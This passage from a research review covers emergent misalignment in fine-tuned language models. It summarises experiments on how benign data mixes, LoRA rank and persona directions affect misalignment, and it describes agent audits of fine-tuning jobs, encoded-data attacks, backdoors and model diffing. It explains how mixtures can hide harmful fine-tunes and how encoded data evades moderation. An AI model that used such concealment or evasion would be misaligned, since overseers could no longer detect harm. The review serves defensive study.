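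| Medical | Generic | 5.6% | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Medical | With situations | 6.0% | 12.8% | 98.6% |

(The in-domain rates are far higher than Kaczér and colleagues' on the same data, probably because the judge is different and the incoherent answers are left out.)

Generic benign data reduced misalignment under the cue by 70% on security advice but only 23% on medical advice. It looked much more effective on the standard questions, where it reduced misalignment by 84% to 95%. With an irrelevant cue, such as a remark about sorting recipe cards, the security and legal models had misalignment rates of 1.1% and 1.7%, so an extra sentence alone did not cause their misalignment. The medical model's rate was 11.7%, which suggests that its misalignment is less closely tied to the subject.

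A cue can turn a general question into a request for advice on the harmful subject, in which case a bad answer is ordinary in-domain behaviour. To check for this, Mai and Kaczér excluded every prompt that could be read that way. With generic data, the misalignment rates on the other prompts were still 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%, so most of the effect was broad misalignment. By contrast, in 74% to 90% of the misaligned answers that persisted with better-targeted data, the model gave bad advice about the situation in the cue instead of answering the question.

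These results come from one small model and one judge, but unlike the experiments on GPT-4o, they cover the harmful task as well as the standard and cued questions. Mai and Kaczér also trained the same model on Dubiński and colleagues' recipe mix. It gave misaligned answers to 74.8% of held-out requests for fish recipes but only 5.4% of standard questions.

### Defence, accident or concealment

A fine-tuning service can add benign data to every job to protect its customers' users from side effects. A developer can also create such a mixture by accident, because training data for a large model comes from many teams and suppliers, and the rest of the data dilutes a bad batch from any one of them. In Mai and Kaczér's results, dilution did little to protect the affected subject. When only a tenth of the examples were bad advice, misalignment was 1.7% to 2.4% on standard questions, 11.5% to 22.0%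 with a cue, and 83% to 96% on questions about the subject of the bad advice.

Some evidence of this comes from models that were not deliberately fine-tuned to be harmful. Dubiński and colleagues describe an Anthropic study of models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. The training data may not need to contain bad examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that fine-tuning on well-behaved answers about a subject such as privacy could raise misalignment on that subject, to 31.2% in one small Llama model, without considerably changing results on broad tests.

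Someone who wanted to hide a harmful fine-tune could submit the same kind of mixture. None of these studies tested an attacker, but the defenders' figures show high suppression with nearly full retention, which is what an attacker would want. A tester can't tell from the finished model which of the three produced it, but can still find out whether the harm is there, which is more useful than knowing the motive.

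The decisive test uses in-domain questions, which cover the subject of the model's harmful fine-tuning. If a model passes the standard questions but still gives harmful in-domain answers much more often than a matched control, the benign data has hidden the harm or at least left it in place. If the in-domain rate has also fallen to the control's level, the harm is largely gone.

If a tester doesn't know the subject, the next best test is to add cues to the standard questions. A misalignment rate well above the base model's is strong evidence of confined misalignment, but a low rate is only weak evidence against it. Mai and Kaczér's security model, trained with the better-targeted benign data, gave misaligned answers only 2.6% of the time under a cue but still gave bad answers to 92.9% of security questions.

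Testing many subjects need not take more answers than the standard test. At the 22.3% rate that GPT-4o showed under the coding prompt, 12 answers per cue are enough, so the standard test's 1,200 answers would cover 100 cues. At the recipe model's highest reported rate, 8.7%, each cue would take 33 answers, so 1,200 answers would cover 36 cues.

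## Experiments on low-rank and full fine-tuning

Unlike a KL penalty, which changes the training loss, or replay, which changes the data, a low-rank update limits how much of the model can change during training. This limit might also reduce damage outside the fine-tuning task. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) provides some support from ordinary fine-tuning. It reports that LoRA shifts a model's next-token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, and that the shift is concentrated in places such as the start of a sentence.

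Full fine-tuning trains all dk entries of a weight matrix with d rows and k columns. LoRA at rank r trains the r(d + k) entries of two thin matrices, B and A, which it multiplies together to form the update. Activations in Qwen2.5-32B, the model in the main experiment below, have 5,120 dimensions. For a square matrix of that width, full fine-tuning trains about 26.2 million numbers, a rank-1 update trains 10,240 (0.04% as many), and a rank-64 update trains 655,360 (2.5%).

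An update with few trainable parameters can still change the model a lot. Its rank limits how many directions it can move the model in, while the scaling factor and the values in B and A determine how far it moves the model in each. If a general tendency to misbehave corresponds to one direction, rank 1 may be enough to strengthen it.

### Rank-1 updates

Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 LoRA update, or adapter, is enough to produce emergent misalignment. Their models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Saxena and Domingues and colleagues both treat the rank-1 result as established.

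Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment by training one rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. The misalignment rate rose sharply, as it did with a rank-32 update across the whole model. Turner and colleagues had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden change in the direction of the adapter's weights. Rao and colleagues saw this change in the first round of harmful training but not in a later round, so a fine-tuning service couldn't rely on it to detect harmful training.

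Even the lowest possible rank therefore does not prevent broad misalignment. Determining whether it reduces misalignment requires comparing several ranks on the same data.

### Insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B

Drake and Eberstadt made that comparison by training Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from Betley and colleagues' experiment, using LoRA at rank 32 in some runs and full fine-tuning in others. They also trained matched controls on secure code. They used both the chat version and the raw pretrained version. Their misalignment rates are shares of all answers to the eight standard questions, including incoherent answers and answers written as code.

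In the chat model, the misalignment rate was 3.41% after LoRA and 0.34% after full fine-tuning. In the pretrained model, the rates were 1.84% and 0.06%. Compared with the secure-code controls, LoRA raised the chat model's rate by 3.31 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 6.28). Full fine-tuning raised it by 0.16 points, which is compatible with no effect. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning held across four random seeds. Full fine-tuning still produced little misalignment when the learning rate and training length were changed.

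The rate also fell as the rank of the LoRA update rose.

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

A model trained on code often answers ordinary questions with code, which lowers the misalignment rate without making the model behave better. Counting only coherent prose answers removes this effect, and the rate still falls by about 80% between rank 1 and rank 64. The shift to code matters most between ranks 32 and 64, where we can infer from the misalignment rates among all answers and among coherent prose answers that the share of coherent prose fell from about 77% to about 42%.

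Full fine-tuning left few prose answers to judge. As a check, Drake and Eberstadt asked a fully fine-tuned coding version of the model to reason step by step. This raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%. At most 1.8% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned.

Each rank in the table had one training run. Other results at rank 32 were 3.41% and 4.75%, so the difference between ranks 8 and 32 is less certain than the overall fall from rank 1 to rank 64. Smaller models in the same family, with 14 and 7 billion weights, did not show this pattern. Insecure code barely misaligned them, with rates at or below about 2% at every rank, so changing the rank could not reduce misalignment much.

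The effect on the harmful skill itself is much less clear. The insecure-code rate was low and erratic across the LoRA ranks. After full fine-tuning it was 10.8%, and Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the model had learned the narrow task without the broad misbehaviour. But the rate for their secure-code control was 9.7%, and the control's code had only a slightly better average security score (37.2 against 32.0). Given these small differences, the off-target rate could be low partly because full fine-tuning taught less harm than intended.

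### Bad advice spreads either way

Full fine-tuning did not confine the effects of training on bad medical advice. After this training, 22.12% of the 32B chat model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, as were 21.25% of the pretrained model's. After training on good medical advice, the rates were 1.00% and 0.88%. A 7B model trained on the bad advice had a rate of about 24%, so the effect doesn't depend on the larger size.

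Drake and Eberstadt also tried risky financial advice, which gave 13.9%, and reckless advice about extreme sports, which gave 6.4% (averages over the two versions of the model, with one run each). The order of the results doesn't match how openly harmful the training answers were. In separate ratings of the four datasets, the sports advice was the most openly harmful and the insecure code the least.

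They did not train the 32B model on this advice with LoRA. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* compared LoRA ranks in four smaller models, on datasets that included bad medical advice, and found the opposite trend.

| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 10% | 23% |
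| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 19% | 25% |
| All four | 7% | 23% | 29% |

The combined rate is 76% lower at rank 4 than at rank 128. This drop may reflect suppression or weaker learning of the harmful task, and the paper gives no in-domain rates that would help distinguish the two. Weaker learning seems likely because each run had only 1,000 examples and updated only part of the attention layers, a kind of restriction that weakened learning in Thinking Machines' tests. The other two datasets were sycophancy and insecure code. The published rates are not separated by dataset, and each combination had one run.

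Full fine-tuning of the same four models on risky financial advice and on subtly wrong professional advice produced misalignment rates between 17% and 37% in all 24 runs. On the professional advice, Qwen's rate rose from 12–18% with LoRA to 28–34% with full fine-tuning. The paper suggests that LoRA's low rank had limited Qwen's misalignment.

These results may reflect two opposing effects. With a larger update, the model can learn more of the harmful task, which should increase misalignment when the task is close to general misbehaviour. But a larger update may also let the model learn the task without changing its general behaviour, which should reduce misalignment. If so, which effect is stronger would depend on the data and the model.

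### The persona as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt explain the second effect by building on the persona account, in which harmful fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character that the model already represents. In their explanation, a rank-1 update has little capacity for a skill as specific as putting subtle holes in working code, so strengthening the character is an easy way to lower the loss. With more capacity, the model can learn to write such code directly, and strengthening the character no longer helps. Bad medical advice, on this account, is so close to broad misbehaviour that a model learns both together, whatever the capacity.

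They tested this with a persona direction, the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. They calculated the cosine between that direction and each fine-tune's change in activations, where 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. On insecure code, the cosine was 0.17 for LoRA at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. On secure code, it was about zero for LoRA. The weights showed a similar contrast. In the chat model, the insecure-code LoRA update lay along the persona direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 times for the secure-code and fully fine-tuned models.

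The match is weak in absolute terms, since a cosine of 0.17 means that the persona direction accounts for only about 3% of the squared length of the change. After full fine-tuning, the secure-code models moved away from the persona almost as much as the insecure-code models did, which makes the negative value less informative. The averages across four seeds were −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code.

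To test whether the persona direction causes misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt extracted it from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another model that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, averaged over three seeds, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction. They left out a fourth seed because its source model gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to define a direction. In the reverse test, removing the persona direction from a model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction made almost no difference.

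The transplant is good evidence that the direction can cause some misalignment, although the effect is small. The direction was also detectable before the harmful fine-tuning, as the shortcut account requires. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this part of the account, using a persona extracted before any harmful training.

If the account is right, moving towards the persona should also lower the training loss. In the original chat model, it lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, the slope was only −0.004, which fits the idea that the shortcut was no longer needed. In the 7B model, moving towards the persona did not lower the loss, which fits the flat misalignment rates at that size. However, the slope on secure code in the 32B model was −0.37, about 70% as steep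 as on insecure code, so most of the reduction in loss seems to have little to do with security holes.

Blocking the shortcut gave mixed results. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction during LoRA training on insecure code, 2.0% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. But steering a 7B model away from its persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the misalignment rate from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds. They suggest that training overcompensated for the steering. A service that suppressed a known persona direction in every fine-tuning job could therefore make some models more misaligned.

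A small text classifier provides a loose analogy for the shortcut. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the weight changes that clear examples and disputed examples would produce. With a rank-4 update, the cosine similarity between the two stayed at about 0.80 during training, while under full fine-tuning it fell to about 0.25. A low rank may therefore push different examples towards a shared weight change, though this was a single run on a very different kind of task.

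### Why forgetting less need not mean misbehaving less

The insecure-code result seems to conflict with Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. They measured forgetting in Llama-2-7B with tests of common sense and school science. After training on coding instructions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414 on those tests, while a rank-64 LoRA model averaged 0.509. On a programming test, LoRA scored 0.358 at rank 16 and 0.417 at rank 64. It matched full fine-tuning's score of about 0.50 only at rank 256.

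The two findings can both be true because forgetting is a loss of ability, while emergent misalignment is a change in how the model uses its abilities. A model can keep its common sense and knowledge of science when fine-tuning strengthens a character it already represents. Full fine-tuning could erode more of that knowledge without changing the character.

Drake and Eberstadt's measurements support this distinction. Full fine-tuning on insecure code shifted the chat model's activations about 1.75 times as far as rank-1 LoRA did. It also moved them about twice as far back towards the pretrained model as rank-32 LoRA did. Even so, the fully fine-tuned model gave fewer misaligned answers than either LoRA model.

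Drake and Eberstadt also tested the effect of update size directly, by penalising the distance between the new and old weights during full fine-tuning. The strongest penalty reduced the insecure-code rate from 9.9% to zero, but the off-target rate did not fall. It was 0.12% (1 of 800 answers) without the penalty and 1.12% (9 of 800) with it, and they treat both as noise. Because the off-target rate was near zero even without the penalty, the test can't show whether a smaller update would reduce misalignment that had already spread.

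Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when the two performed equally well on the task. But some training settings made LoRA forget more, with almost no difference in task accuracy.

### Whether low rank confines harm

There is no good evidence that low-rank fine-tuning confines harm. Confining harm would mean reducing off-target misalignment while leaving most of the in-domain harm in place, and none of these experiments shows both. When Qwen2.5-32B was fine-tuned on insecure code, lower ranks made the misalignment broader. In the 7B to 9B models, lower ranks reduced misalignment, but probably because the models also learned less of the harmful behavior they were trained on.

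Backdoor experiments don't clearly favor LoRA or full fine-tuning. The LoRA version of Petrowitsch and colleagues' compliance backdoor leaked more than the fully fine-tuned one, but adapters don't typically leak. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), 59 of 75 adapter-trained models never produced their backdoor response on 1,000 clean prompts, and the other 16 produced it on at most five.

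Full fine-tuning does not reliably confine harm either. Drake and Eberstadt point out that full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Drake and Eberstadt's own rank comparison and much of their evidence for the shortcut come from one model family, and several of the results come from single runs. They also trained Gemma-2-27B on insecure code. It wrote insecure code about twice as often as its control (21% against 10%), but its misalignment rate was only 1.7%, against 0.5% for the control, a difference that could be due to chance.

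The near-zero rate after full fine-tuning was also measured with the eight standard questions, which missed the rise in discrimination that EMERGE found after insecure-code training. The format of the questions also affects the rate. Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time in the plain text format used for training and 2.1% in the usual chat format. They did not add the coding prompts that exposed hidden misalignment in GPT-4o.

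A defender can't assume that either a small adapter or a full fine-tune is safer. If answers are independent, a tester needs 28 answers from the rank-1 insecure-code model for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, and about 880 from the model fully fine-tuned on insecure code. The tester needs only 12 from the model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

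## Audits of fine-tuning jobs, including encoded training data

A fine-tuning service holds the training data, so it can base its tests on what it finds there. But in many attacks no single training example looks harmful, and an attacker can encode harmful data so that plain-text review and plain-language tests find nothing.

Automatic filters are a weak defence against such data. Egler and colleagues ran the datasets from eight attacks through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flags harmful text, and it flagged nothing in most of them. The two datasets with the most flagged examples were both adapted from HelpSteer, a harmless public dataset, and the tool flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer too. In one of those two, 1% of the examples were harmful, and the tool flagged none of that 1%. A service that rejected every dataset with a flagged example would therefore have rejected HelpSteer and accepted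 most of the attacks.

### An agent that investigates each job

Egler and colleagues gave the task to an auditing agent, a language model that can use tools and choose its next step. They used Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions but no extra training. They avoided the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material.

The agent can open individual training examples or request a summary of the whole dataset. A smaller model writes the summary, working through the dataset in chunks so that it reads every example. The agent can also ask the fine-tuned model and its base model the same question and compare their answers. Finally, it can run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and a judge model counts the harmful answers.

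Once the agent suspects a particular attack, it can adapt the benchmark to it, for example by adding a system prompt from the training data, inserting a possible trigger or encoding the requests. It can write code to help with this. After about 20 turns, it reports its evidence and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The service chooses a threshold and treats any job that reaches it as an attack.

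In one audit, the agent noticed a recurring system prompt in the training data of a GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tune. With that prompt, the model gave harmful answers to 84% of the benchmark requests, compared with 10% under an ordinary prompt. The base model gave none with the same recurring prompt, so the fine-tuning had caused the change. (The coding and fishing cues in the replay experiments work on the same principle, since they also resemble the training data.)

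### Eight attacks and five harmless jobs

The test set had 13 models, eight from attacks and five from harmless jobs. All were fine-tuned from GPT models on OpenAI's service, whose existing checks had not stopped them. Two of the attacks used a recurring system prompt and two used encoded data. The other four used insecure code, insecure code that appeared only with a trigger, a dataset with 1% harmful examples, and number sequences from a misaligned teacher model. The harmless jobs used two general assistant datasets, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and the educational version of the insecure-code data.

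Egler and colleagues audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 audits of harmless jobs per set. The table shows the share of attack audits that raised an alarm at three false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless audits that raised an alarm.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
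| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, dataset summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of the previous row, plus code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

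When the agent could question the models but not see the training data, it did barely better than chance. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 1.4% of attacks, while random alarms would catch 1%.

The headline detection rate of 56.2% with all the tools depends heavily on one audit. With 100 harmless audits, a 1% false positive rate is a single false alarm, and raising the threshold to remove it cuts detection to 6.2%. The agent with data, questions and the adapted benchmark looks more dependable, because it caught 45.3% of attacks with no false alarms. It also ranked jobs better overall. A randomly chosen attack audit outscored a randomly chosen harmless one about 87% of the time with those tools and about 81% with the full set, counting ties as half.

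More tools can make the ranking worse because they also help the agent find faults in harmless models. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and a model trained on one of the assistant datasets complied with a lightly disguised request that its base model had decoded and refused. Whether the educational code is harmless is also debatable, because in Dubiński and colleagues' tests it led to conditional misalignment in GPT-4.1 but almost none in GPT-4o. Egler and colleagues used GPT-4o, so their model is probably harmless, but another model trained on the same file might not be.

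With all the tools, the agent caught every attack at least once at the 1% rate. The backdoored code received some of the highest scores, but its trigger was a conspicuous marker string. Egler and colleagues also suspect that Claude's training data included material about sleeper agents. They expect the agent to miss some triggers that depend on meaning.

The number sequences were the hardest to detect, and the agent often caught them for a doubtful reason, flagging the wording of the prompts as a possible jailbreak. In one audit it reported serious risks even though the fine-tuned model had given fewer harmful answers on the benchmark than its base model (4.33% against 5.33%).

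### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

A 1% false positive rate sounds low, but nearly all the jobs a service receives are presumably honest. If a share p of jobs is malicious, the detector catches a share d of them and f is its false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

The table applies this to 100,000 jobs with d = 56.2% and f = 1%.

| Malicious jobs | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
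|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 562 | 438 | 990 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 | 44 | 999 | 5.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

If one job in a thousand is malicious, about 19 of every 20 alarms are for honest customers. The audit also misses 44 of every 100 malicious jobs. An alarm still raises the chance that a job is malicious from 0.1% to 5.3%, which justifies a closer look but not a ban on the customer.

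These figures are also very uncertain. Even if the 100 harmless audits were independent, one false alarm among them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. In the one-in-a-thousand case, the share of correct alarms could then be anywhere from 1% to 69%. The audits were not independent, because they repeatedly checked only five jobs. Those jobs were also deliberately difficult, so ordinary customers' jobs might cause fewer false alarms.

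Repeating the audit seems to help. Egler and colleagues tested a "super-agent" that reads the reports from ten separate audits and then investigates further. When it could only inspect the data and question both models, it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit of this kind cost about $1, less than 1% of the average $120 price of a fine-tune, so ten would cost about $10. A service could afford to audit every job once and reserve the longer procedure for jobs the first audit flags.

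It would also need to keep a record of each customer's alarms. If each attempt independently had a 43.8% chance of passing, an attacker who submitted three malicious jobs would have an 82% chance of getting at least one through.

### Detecting encoded training data

The agent caught both encoded attacks at least some of the time. It worked out the encoding from the training examples, wrote a harmful request in the same form and sent it to the base and fine-tuned models. In one case the base model asked for clarification, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful reply that the agent could decode. That difference is strong evidence of an attack, and the agent can find it without a list of known encodings.

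The method works only if the auditor can learn the encoding. The agent had more trouble reading and writing one of the two encodings, and it caught the attack that used that encoding less reliably. Detection also varied with the auditor model. With the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of all attacks at a 1% false positive rate, against 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better, although stronger fine-tuned models may also learn harder encodings. An attacker could also write training examples meant to mislead the auditor. Egler and colleagues' attempts to distract it failed, but they think a more skilled attacker might succeed.

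In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to audit fine-tuned models without reading the training data. They built about 600 fine-tunes of Llama-3.3-70B with known behaviours and used them to train one LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. A service could train such an adapter once and attach it to each new fine-tune of the same base model.

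They tested the adapter on nine models trained on encoded harmful data, which was unlike anything in the adapter's training data. A second step condensed the models' answers into five guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and the method identified seven of the nine models at least once. The adapter revealed that the models complied with harmful requests, but it never revealed the encoding.

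The 57.8% can't be compared with the auditing agent's 56.2%. The adapter had five guesses, and the encoded test included no harmless fine-tunes, so its false positive rate is unknown. Another test by Shenoy and colleagues suggests that false reports could be a problem. When models had been trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% of answers reported something like this, but so did 15.8% of answers from similar models without that training.

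The adapter's success also varies widely with the fine-tune. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tried the approach on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, one of them a control with no hidden behaviour, and the report rate ranged from 100% to 0%. A service would therefore be unwise to clear a job because the model reported nothing. (Classifiers that read activations can detect encoded harm too, even with encodings absent from their training, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025).)

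### Reading the data or questioning the model

Later work supports the view that the training data is more useful to an auditor than general questions. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studied Qwen2.5 models that encouraged extreme action in favour of one politician, but only under a narrow condition. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition. An auditor who didn't know which politician was involved never discovered it with any of five questioning methods, even when the auditor knew the condition. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest success rate for any of the three main models was 17%.

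Lamerton and Roger also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random training conversations from each of several datasets were, on a scale from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the harmful part. When 3.125% was harmful, one of the three conversations with the top rating did. They argue that even one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

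That rule would probably catch too many honest customers. In each of the three diluted datasets, two harmless conversations, or about 2%, also got the top rating. At that rate, a sample of 100 harmless conversations has an 87% chance of containing at least one with the top rating. The estimate rests on six conversations, and the harmless data came from real chatbot users, whose messages may be more alarming than a typical customer's training data. A service would do better to compare the number of flagged examples with the number in similar honest datasets, or to test the model on whatever the flagged examples have in common.

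Some new methods are meant for auditors without access to the training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) runs a fixed set of prompts for each candidate task through the fine-tuned model and its base to try to identify which task an attacker has poisoned. It needs only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position, but it assumes the poisoned task is among the candidates. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's answers back to it as prompts, on the theory that a backdoored model will drift towards the harmful patterns in its training data. In several open models, this triggered hidden backdoors more reliably than repeating fixed prompts.

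### What providers check

The published checks are simpler than these audits. OpenAI tests finished models in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content, illicit instructions and advice that breaks its policies. None is specifically about insecure code or deception. If a model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories it failed. Honest customers can use this information to fix their data, but attackers can also use it to work out what to change.

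According to its March 2025 documentation, Microsoft screened the training data, stopped the job if harmful content exceeded a set severity, and tested the finished model for harmful responses before making it available. Both companies' checks could catch openly harmful data or a model that answers ordinary harmful requests. The descriptions don't mention tests adapted to the customer's data. Such tests made the biggest difference to the auditing agent's performance when no false alarms were allowed.

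Other services promise less or leave more to the customer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* give the company the right, "but not the obligation", to monitor customers' use of its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* shows customers how to add their own evaluation, but its example checks fluency, which is a measure of quality rather than safety.

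False alarms also happen in practice. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer who was training a model to plan data analyses reported that it had failed the safety check. A dataset that had passed earlier now failed too, with the same settings. According to the reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. The forum's list of threads on *fine tuning problems* includes a 2025 question about a training file that the service rejected after it had passed the public moderation tool. These complaints don't provide an error rate, but they show that the checks also burden honest customers.

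### Cases outside the laboratory

Many harmful fine-tunes are public and openly labelled, so a keyword search can find them without an audit. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks.

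Attackers have also used model pages to spread ordinary malware. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release that stole data from Windows users. The copy recorded about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the number. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November an AI agent published a supposedly fine-tuned Llama model whose files contained, instead of weights, a program that steals passwords and keys. In both cases the harm was in the accompanying code, so scanning the files for malware would be more useful than questioning the model.

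There seems to be no well-documented public case of a real attacker hiding harmful behaviour in a fine-tuned model, either on a hosted service or on a model hub. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful one would be hard to notice and a service that caught one might not announce it. Researchers have put such models through OpenAI's live service, so the attack is possible, but nobody outside the providers can say which row of the base-rate table is closest to the truth.

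## Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights and activations with its base

Someone who has downloaded both a fine-tuned model and its base can use model diffing to look for what the fine-tuning changed. Prompt tests can miss a backdoor or misalignment confined to one subject, but model diffing might expose it because the changed weights are there whatever the prompt.

The difficulty is turning billions of small numerical differences into something a person can read. Researchers have tried this with the models' activations, output probabilities and weights.

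### Differences in activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training on one narrow subject changes a model's activations even when it reads text that has nothing to do with that subject. Its four-step method assumes that the defender knows nothing about the training data.

1. Run both models on the same 10,000 passages of random web text and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage.
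2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average over the passages.
3. Translate the average difference into words. One way is to apply the model's final step, which normally turns an activation into scores for the next token. Another is to insert the difference into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a token, and see which token it repeats.
4. Add an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. This steering exaggerates whatever the fine-tune taught.

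For the token at position j, the average difference over N passages x is

δⱼ = (1/N) Σ [h_ft,j(x) − h_base,j(x)],

where h_ft and h_base are the activations of the fine-tuned and base models. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to one passage, so what remains is a shift that the model makes whatever it reads. For a small Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the words that came out included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks.

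The team applied the method to 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models of 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had become emergently misaligned after training on bad medical, sports or financial advice. Another six had been trained to play a guessing game about a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. A GPT-5 agent read the words and the steered answers, asked the base and fine-tuned models up to five questions, and described what the fine-tuning was for. A second model graded each description from 1 to 5.

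The agent identified the broad objective (a grade of at least 2) for 91% of the models, and for 82% when it could ask no questions. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. A grade of 2 is a low bar, though, because for the misaligned models it required only naming the right subject or observing that the advice was bad. The first agent reached a grade of at least 4 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent. From the readouts alone, the first agent reliably noticed something wrong in three of the six misaligned models.

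Knowing only the subject of the fine-tuning is still very useful to a defender. If the training was about finance, for example, the defender knows to ask the model questions about finance.

The defender may not need the exact base model. For five sets of false facts in two models, Minder and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned chat model with the raw pretrained version, so the difference included the developer's chat training too. The trace was fainter than with the exact base model, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly.

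### Why the trace appears, and how it fades

Minder and colleagues think that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by favouring cake on every prompt. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the base model's. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, so the bias had been helping there. On ordinary text, loss fell in two of the three. The result for the third, a small Gemma model, was hard to interpret because replacing activations along almost any direction disrupted the model.

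Adding other subjects to the fine-tuning data weakened the trace, as expected if overfitting to one subject causes it. The team mixed random web text into the data for three sets of false facts. One part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data reduced the trace substantially. With equal parts, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 for any model. The models still learned the false facts, though somewhat less well. In the smallest Llama model, both the trace and the learning dropped sharply. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

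Replay may weaken the activation trace as well as hide the side effects of harmful fine-tuning, so activations may not expose what replay hides. This is an inference, because these mixtures contained false facts and web text, not harmful advice and ordinary chat.

Mixing in chat data doesn't always hide the traces of fine-tuning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that words such as "Cooking" and "Ingredient" were readable in the activation differences of models trained on false facts about cake, and that mixing made the activations look less natural.

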